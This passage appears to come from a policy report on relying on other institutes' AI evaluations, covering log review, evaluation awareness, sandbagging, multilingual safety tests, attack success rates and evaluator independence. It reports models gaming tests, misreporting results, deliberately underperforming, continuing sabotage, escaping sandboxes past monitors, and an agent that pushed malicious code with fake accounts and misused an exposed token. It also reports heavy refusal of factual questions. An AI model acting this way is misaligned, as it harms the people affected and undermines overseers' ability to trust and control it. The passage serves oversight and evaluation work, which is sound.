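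In a secure joint run, staff from both institutions run the test together on one controlled system. The relying evaluator sees the tasks and logs but takes no copies. Members of the International Network have already worked together to test agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information, in the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). A joint run takes a lot of staff time, and the developer may still see the tasks unless it puts the model on the controlled system or agrees to keep no data.

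For most decisions, canary strings and a random sample of ten tasks are probably enough. If a decision depends entirely on one or two private tasks, as with a simulated hospital network, the ministry should pay for an inspector to examine them.

### Reviewing the logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, treats how many logs to sample when validating an automated log search as an open question. For a human review, 60 successes and 60 failures are a reasonable start. If 5% of the logs in either group have a fault, a random sample of 60 from that group will include at least one faulty log about 95% of the time. The steps below draw partly on the guide.

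1. Check that there is a log for every run, including any the institute discarded, and that the agents could not edit the logs. Check too that they include the commands and the replies. *Transect* (2026), which describes a log analysis tool, notes that reviewers can inspect only what the source records contain.
2. Draw the successes and failures at random, from as many different tasks as possible. Several models found the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks, so one log from each of 60 tasks is worth much more than six from each of ten.
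3. In each success, find the first place where the answer appears and read back to see how the model got it. The payroll flag would turn up first in the contents of the setup file. If the answer appears with no source at all, the model remembered it or guessed.
4. In each failure, look for missing tools, refusals, exhausted budgets and correct answers that the grader rejected.
5. Read any suspicious logs that the draw missed, such as very short successes, or hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. Keep these apart from the random sample, or they will distort the estimated rate of faults.
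6. Search the remaining logs automatically. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives several language models a list of known cheats and the intended solution, then combines their verdicts. Read some of the logs that the search did not flag, to see what it misses.

The last step is necessary because a sample of 60 is poor at finding rare faults:

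| Share of logs with the fault | Chance that 60 random logs include at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | Over 99% |

A reviewer would need to read about 1,000 logs to have the same 95% chance of finding cheating as rare as CAISI saw on Cybench. Cheating that rare hardly matters for most decisions. If none of the 60 successes involved cheating, the true share among successes is probably below 5%. Excluding cheating would then lower a 40% success rate by at most about two percentage points. But if the decision rests on a single success, or on ten attempts at one network, the reviewer should read all the relevant logs rather than a sample.

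The review can still miss a memorised attack, which may look legitimate in the log. Changing the flags for every run would stop a model from passing with memorised flags, but not from following a memorised route through the network. To rule that out, the institute would have to move the payroll file, change the weaknesses that lead to it, and run the test again.

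## Relying on alignment and safeguard results

Suppose the health ministry must also decide whether to let hospitals use the model as an office assistant with access to their files. It wants to know whether the model will open records unrelated to its work. The institute ran the holiday calendar task 300 times on its imitation company, and the model never opened the payroll server. The logs are complete, and the tested system matches the one the hospitals would use. The ministry can still infer less about the model in a hospital from this result than it could from an equally careful capability test.

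### Why a tendency transfers less easily than an ability

When testers measure an ability, they can aim for the model's best attempt, and one genuine success shows that it can do the task. A tendency has no best attempt to aim for, so testers have to choose which scenarios to use. If they search for the scenario that brings out the worst behaviour, they learn that the behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen in a hospital, for example. If they use ordinary office work, the rate they measure depends on which kinds of work they choose.

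The ministry wants a weighted average:

*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *r* is how often the model misbehaves in one kind of situation, and each *w* is the share of the hospital's work that falls into it. In an invented example, the model misbehaves in 0.1% of routine tasks and in 10% of tasks where a deadline conflicts with a rule. If 2% of tasks involve such a conflict, the overall rate is 0.3%. If 20% do, it is about 2%. The institute can measure the rates for its own scenarios, but it doesn't know the hospital's mix of work, and some hospital situations may not resemble any of its scenarios.

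AISI's results show how much the scenario matters. To test whether models sabotage safety research, AISI has them act as research assistants inside an AI company, a method described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In a round that included Mythos Preview, AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did, which is a reason to prefer it that the first result did not provide.

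A single sentence in the instructions can change a safety result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work tentative, as it took a few days and covered one task. If the effect is real, two institutes could run the same task on Fable 5.2 and report very different rates because only one of them mentioned the benchmark.

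### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the companies looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for misuse and abilities that could undermine oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so they would not interrupt the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products that customers used.

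OpenAI's most elaborate test measured scheming in 13 scenarios that Apollo Research helped design, each of which put a model's goals in conflict. In one, OpenAI gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it claimed to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

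Two models with the same average scheming rate over 13 scenarios can behave very differently in a particular scenario. A model that schemes in 65% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 5%, as does a model that schemes in 5% of runs of every scenario. A hospital whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more scheming from the first model than from the second. OpenAI noticed the influence of outliers and also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

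Whether other results were good depended on what the tester valued. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. They made few false statements as a result, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in a test about real people. A hospital might prefer the refusals, while a company building a general search tool might not.

The two halves of the exercise also gave different results on whether reasoning makes models safer. OpenAI took Anthropic's tests as outside confirmation that its reasoning models, such as o3, were robust. In OpenAI's own scheming tests, however, reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than the others. Anthropic also found weaknesses in how OpenAI's models handled misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out, had improved on both. Customers reading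 the results in late August were therefore reading about older models.

OpenAI found its tests easy to run on Claude but wanted more shared test software and standards. It did not try to compare the models exactly, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. Some tests also favoured one side because of how they were developed. In one, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude did well, but nobody had searched for Claude's weak points in the same way. OpenAI had similarly developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models.

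Differences in the models' features caused another problem. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude did not have, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding the message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out made the comparison fairer, but a school using GPT-4.1 with a developer message would have needed the score with the message included.

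### Two analyses of the Mythos 5 incident

A later incident, in July 2026, made AISI pause its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI and Anthropic agreed on what the model did but not on what to expect from its successors. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model's cyber safeguards were off.

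Anthropic and AISI analysed the incident separately and published on the same day in October. AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation and asked the model about the limits of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar behaviour in other companies' models.

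According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both institutions found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A hospital could expect better behaviour if training explains the improvement, but not necessarily if awareness of being evaluated does.

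Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model may have recognised the test and been play-acting. That seems right, because in this incident Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way while it was attacking a real person. A bad alignment result therefore carries over better than a clean one, just as a successful attack carries over better than a failed one. But a bad result shows only that the behaviour can occur, since many test scenarios are much more stressful than ordinary work.

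### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes alignment results that show no problems less reliable, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) raised the problem again in December. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives the 96% figure.

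If the model in the calendar task were equally suspicious, it would think about being tested in all but about 12 of 300 runs. With no misbehaviour in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below 1%, but with none in 12 it could be as high as 22%. The ministry would therefore know little about how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

That may be too pessimistic. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a model that is suspicious in every test may be just as suspicious in a hospital. If so, the 300 runs are representative. The ministry needs to know whether suspicion changes what the model does, and whether the model is more suspicious in tests than in ordinary use.

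Published figures on awareness are seldom enough to answer either question, and they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% doesn't contradict AISI's 96%, which counts runs where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

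The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found similar awareness of safety tests in several Chinese models and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for it.

peralice's experiment is a cheap way to measure the effect: run the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test and compare the rates. It can't detect suspicion that both versions trigger equally. For that, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to examine models internally and sometimes to steer them, which means changing their internal activity during a test. If testers weaken the model's recognition of a test this way and its behaviour stays the same, a clean result becomes much stronger. Reading the model's written reasoning helps less, since some awareness never appears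 there and an outside evaluator may not be allowed to see the reasoning at all.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can also make capability results unreliable. In the scheming tests that OpenAI ran for its exchange with Anthropic, one scenario led o3 to believe that a high score would trigger "unlearning", the removal of some of its knowledge. In one run, o3 planned in its reasoning to score exactly 50% and picked out questions to answer wrongly, so someone who saw only that score would have underestimated its ability.

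To test for this, evaluators give a model an incentive to do badly and compare its scores with those from a control condition without the incentive. GPT-5.5 scored near-perfectly in Apollo's sandbagging test, which OpenAI has cited, so it showed no sign of holding back. However, it showed awareness of being tested in 52% of samples in the sandbagging condition and 0% of the controls, so it seems to have recognised the test from the incentive. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag when offered this incentive, but weaker evidence about an incentive it wouldn't recognise as part of a test, such as a hint, buried in a long document, that high scores would delay its release.

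An evaluator relying on another's results can ignore sandbagging when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, because a model can't succeed by underperforming. When a model fails, the evaluator should check whether its scores drop on exactly the tasks that would count against it. For example, a model that writes complex software but fails at simple exploits deserves closer examination.

### One test in ten languages

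Hospitals also serve people who don't speak English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science studied how well safety results hold in other languages. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore's institute led the project and ran two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety rules).

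The models appear in the results only as A and B, so readers can't tell which is which. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B scored above 60%. For both models, scores in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English score.

Individual results varied more than these averages. Resistance to jailbreaking fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. An English result can therefore give a rough estimate of the average in another language, but it is a poor guide to any particular risk.

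Sometimes a model looks safe because it lacks an ability. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models appeared to resist some harmful requests in less common languages because they did not understand the requests. A later model with better language skills could lose that protection.

The standard for an acceptable answer may also need to be adapted to the language and culture. Canada's team judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts written to test misuse were no longer valid tests under that standard. Answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would have been impolite, so a scorer looking for a flat "no" could miss a refusal.

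### How often model judges disagree with people

Vij and colleagues also used a third language model as a judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 6.7% in Korean and between 8% and 11% in French, Farsi and Mandarin Chinese. It was 15% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese.

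The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning and missed the harmful information.

The disagreement rate limits how wrong a judge's overall score can be. If the judge rated 90% of Japanese answers acceptable and disagreed with humans on 18.9% of them, the share humans would rate acceptable could be anywhere from about 71% to 91%. The lower end is more likely if the judge is usually too lenient. When two institutes use different judges, a ten-point difference between their safety rates may come entirely from the judging.

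Judges disagreed with humans more often when they had to assess actions. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks in the *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in which the same group of countries gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for harm directly, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or website, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Part of the increase may come from a better procedure, because the organisers now kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

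Both judges were usually more lenient than humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An evaluator therefore can't use an adjustment worked out in one language to correct a judge's scores in another. It needs people to score a sample in every language that matters to its decision.

The agents passed far fewer tasks than the chat models had. The larger agent passed about 46% on average, with a range of about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed about 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing an innocent task or by being unable to use the tools to complete one, so the larger agent's 54% failure rate is not the rate at which it did harm. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. A relying evaluator should ask for separate figures for harmful actions, refusals and technical failures.

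Some of the agents detected that they were in a simulation. One submitted an application under a fake identity while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. The annotators found at least two such cases in English for the larger agent and five for the smaller one. More realistic tools might have prevented some of these cases.

### Comparing attack success rates

The calendar task tests the model when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. If outsiders can send messages to the hospital's assistant, the ministry also needs a safeguard result. This is usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past a product's protections. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue that rates from different testers are often not comparable, because the number of attempts, the judge, the prompts and the attacker's skill can differ.

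As in the payroll task, the success rate per attempt can be far below the success rate over many attempts. If every attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of success, a tester who measures the share of attempts that succeed reports 2%, but one who measures the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 attempts reports 87%.

Testers also choose how to summarise the attempts. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions on the Claude models and its own, then reported how well each model resisted the most harmful tenth of attempts. If a model gave fully harmful answers to 120 of 1,200 attempts and safe answers to the rest, it would resist 90% of attacks but score zero on OpenAI's measure.

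A safety result also depends on which runs the tester leaves out. AISI tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and counting them would lower it to about 16%. The 45% figure is more useful for assessing the risk from a model that has already decided to escape, and the 16% figure for estimating how often a model told to escape does so.

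Automatic graders can favour one company's style. OpenAI's grader gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lower scores for resisting attacks than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap. In one test, the models were asked to help hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but Opus 4 failed even though it offered only lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, so running more questions would not have averaged them out.

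The prompts matter because an attack found on one product may not suit another. They also reflect the rules of whoever chose them. OpenAI chose its 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit, and another company might allow some of the answers.

The attacker's skill is the hardest part to standardise. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, but every system could still be bypassed in some way. A tester who stopped after an hour could have broken the older model and wrongly judged the newer one secure. The time needed is therefore more informative here than a success rate, if the evaluator also reports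 who the attackers were and what they knew in advance.

If the ministry has to compare two products, it should get both sets of logs, have one judge score them and count successes after the same number of attempts. That removes two of the four differences. To remove the other two, one team would have to attack both products for the same length of time, starting with the same requests and adapting its methods to each product.

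### What a clean alignment result supports

The ministry can conclude from the calendar task that this version of the model, with these instructions and tools, probably opens the payroll server in fewer than 1% of runs of this task. The result does not show that the model respects confidentiality in general, or even that it would leave the server alone if updating the calendar required opening it. If the model suspected it was being tested, the ministry should add that condition to the conclusion.

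It should also have someone read the runs a grader flagged. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate close to 0% on almost every task in a larger benchmark and at first attributed the few flagged runs to grader errors, but in those runs the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

More evidence would allow a wider conclusion:

| Further evidence | What the ministry could then conclude |
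|---|---|
| The rate stays low across many scenarios, including ones with conflicting goals or misconduct already under way | The result does not depend on one easy scenario |
| People who speak the hospitals' languages check the scores in each | The result holds in those languages |
| The rate is the same with and without signs of a test | Those signs do not explain the good behaviour |
| The rate stays low when testers weaken the model's recognition of a test from inside | Unspoken awareness is unlikely to explain it either |
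| Another institution gets a low rate with scenarios it wrote itself | The result does not depend on one team's choices |
| A monitored trial in a few hospitals finds no misconduct | The rate is low in ordinary work of that kind |

The monitored trial is the most direct evidence because it uses the hospital's real mix of work, but it can easily miss rare misconduct. If misconduct occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has about a 26% chance of including a case.

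The ministry could also give the assistant an account that cannot open payroll or patient records. The ministry would then rely less on the model behaving well and more on the model being unable to get round the restriction. That is a question of capability, so testers can at least try to elicit the model's best attempt.

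## Checking the evaluator's independence, access and competence

A ministry that has the logs and a sample of the tasks can check much of a test itself. More often it has only a report, and has to trust that the evaluator described the test fairly and left out nothing important. Before relying on the report, the ministry should find out who could have influenced the conclusion, what the evaluator had access to, and how well the evaluator runs tests.

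### Six questions about independence

An evaluator can be a separate organisation and still not be independent, because a developer can influence the result in several ways. The ministry should ask six questions about each test. The answers below are typical, but contracts differ.

| Question | Developer testing its own model | Paid contractor | Non-profit or government institute that the developer lets in | Government testing a foreign model with published weights |
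|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Donors or taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Developer | Developer | Developer, by deciding whom to let in | Government |
| Who sets the scope? | Developer | Both, by contract | Both, by negotiation | Government |
| Who sees drafts? | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Government |
| Who can block publication? | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement | Government |
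| Does future access depend on a welcome result? | No, but sales may | Yes, and so does income | Possibly | No |

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If a report doesn't answer the six questions, the ministry has to ask the evaluator.

A publicly funded institute doesn't rely on developers for income, but it may still rely on them for access to models. AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if it never acts on that reason.

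When the US centre CAISI tests a Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the developer has no influence over the result. The possible bias comes from the US government, which may prefer to hear that a rival's model is weak or easy to misuse. A tester with that preference might attack the safeguards hard but put little work into eliciting the model's capabilities. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI involved a second government, though an allied one. Open weights offer better protection, because anyone with enough computing power can download them and run their own test.

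### Who pays and who can publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how the answers can conflict. METR takes no payment from the company, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it accepted free tokens for an assessment this autumn, mostly for analysing data. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August, so METR doesn't need Anthropic's money.

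In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. One of its criteria for evaluators is that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and picked the evaluators. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

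Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, METR has too few staff, and the two organisations are socially close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The point about access seems the strongest, because Anthropic could still withdraw it even if METR hired more people and moved offices. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund would not solve this problem either, since evaluators would still need each company to grant them access.

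The right to publish has varied from one METR report to the next, even within a few months:

- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, none of them could veto the industry-wide report. METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.
- In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.
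- In October, Anthropic had the right to veto a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.
- Under the newest terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports. It can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on what it removed.

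A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a company, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of those three. The public then sees one unfavourable review in eight instead of three in ten. A statement that the company redacted nothing can't correct this, because it covers only the published review.

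Redaction can also limit what a relying evaluator can check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A relying evaluator can therefore see where evidence is missing, but has to accept METR's interpretation of it. By contrast, METR's Lucas Sato said that nothing METR removed from its GPT-5 report affected the conclusions. Sato listed the removed material, which was mainly the wording of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context.

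### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, the public learned that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal OpenAI's funding of the benchmark before o3's announcement. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. OpenAI had also received many of the problems and their solutions before it announced o3's score. Most of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark reportedly did not know about OpenAI's involvement and believed that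 only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and on a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians, and promised clearer information about funding and data access in future. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the private set, which it was still developing.

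Late disclosure can mislead readers, although none of this shows that the 25.2% score was wrong. If the score had been public on 19 December, a reader would have taken FrontierMath for an outside test with unseen problems. Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it could have used them in other ways. A developer that has the problems and answers can try several prompts or checkpoints on them and report the best result, which is the overfitting that a separate evaluation set exists to prevent. The payment matters less than the access that came with it. If OpenAI had paid the same amount, announced it at the start and never seen a problem, a relying evaluator would have had little reason to discount the score.

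### What each level of access permits

An independent evaluator can only judge what it has access to. The kinds of access below do not build on one another in a fixed order, because an evaluator may read a company's internal documents without handling the model's weights.

| Access | What the evaluator can judge | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What customers could do with it on the day of the test | Whether refusals hid an ability |
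| Version without safeguards | What the model can do in the evaluator's harness | Whether a failure was deliberate |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written reasoning) | Whether the model wrote about cheating, underperforming or being tested | What it did not write down |
| Weights | How far fine-tuning raises the score, and how behaviour changes when testers alter the model's internal activity | How the developer trained and uses the model |
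| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer's evidence supports its public claims | Whether the developer shared everything relevant |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows the value of access to reasoning traces. An automated review of the traces found many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, which scores alone could not have supported.

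As models improve, testing through an interface can fail to establish an upper bound on their abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a bound. Based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

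For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. This is a sensible way to judge a model that is becoming too capable for the available tasks, but it makes the evaluator's conclusion depend on the developer's honesty. The ministry should therefore ask which parts of the evidence the evaluator produced itself.

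Reading internal documents can also change how an evaluator understands a public claim. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was consistent with all of this, but it made the estimate seem more certain than the private version did.

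### Four levels of assurance

A single label for how deeply an auditor looked would save the ministry some of these questions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** is the best that current practice achieves, and they recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI developers. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
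- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

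No published audit appears to have claimed one of these levels. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But the assessment covered only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and AAL-2 calls for a wider view of the company.

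An AAL also doesn't indicate whether the conclusion is still current. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions behind its findings and to lapse when any of them stops being true.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviews of these reports are among the few public examples of one evaluator judging another's evidence in detail.

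The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage their users' work. METR saw an unredacted draft, an internal Anthropic review and written answers, and interviewed staff. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and judged the redactions justified on balance.

For Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on five passages withheld from the public and about two dozen answers to METR's questions. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its main objection was that the alignment assessment might have missed problems, because the model may have recognised the tests and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without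 a major incident. That evidence is not available before a release, so a regulator deciding whether to allow one could not have relied on METR's agreement as much.

METR was harsher in May about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as part of its evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work. METR published its reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and recommended the review of the original, so readers can see which problems Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed them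 out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has therefore endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. Its detailed objections make it less likely that it was simply approving whatever Anthropic concluded. They also make the verdict the least useful part of each review. A ministry that read only "METR agrees" in May would have believed that Anthropic's survey supported the claim, when METR had found the opposite.

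The reviews also show a weakness that better access won't fix. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. An auditor therefore has to rely on judgement instead of measurement. If that is right, other experts also need to see the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in November mattered more than they would have in a field with agreed methods.

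### Competence and safe containment

Independence and access don't make an evaluator good at testing. In a TechCrunch interview about METR's new access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents that show evaluators must now also be able to keep the model inside the test.

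AISI started a cyber evaluation on 25 July in which agents had to break into three simulated networks. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. It named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, although the setup did not work. AISI counted 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's model. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

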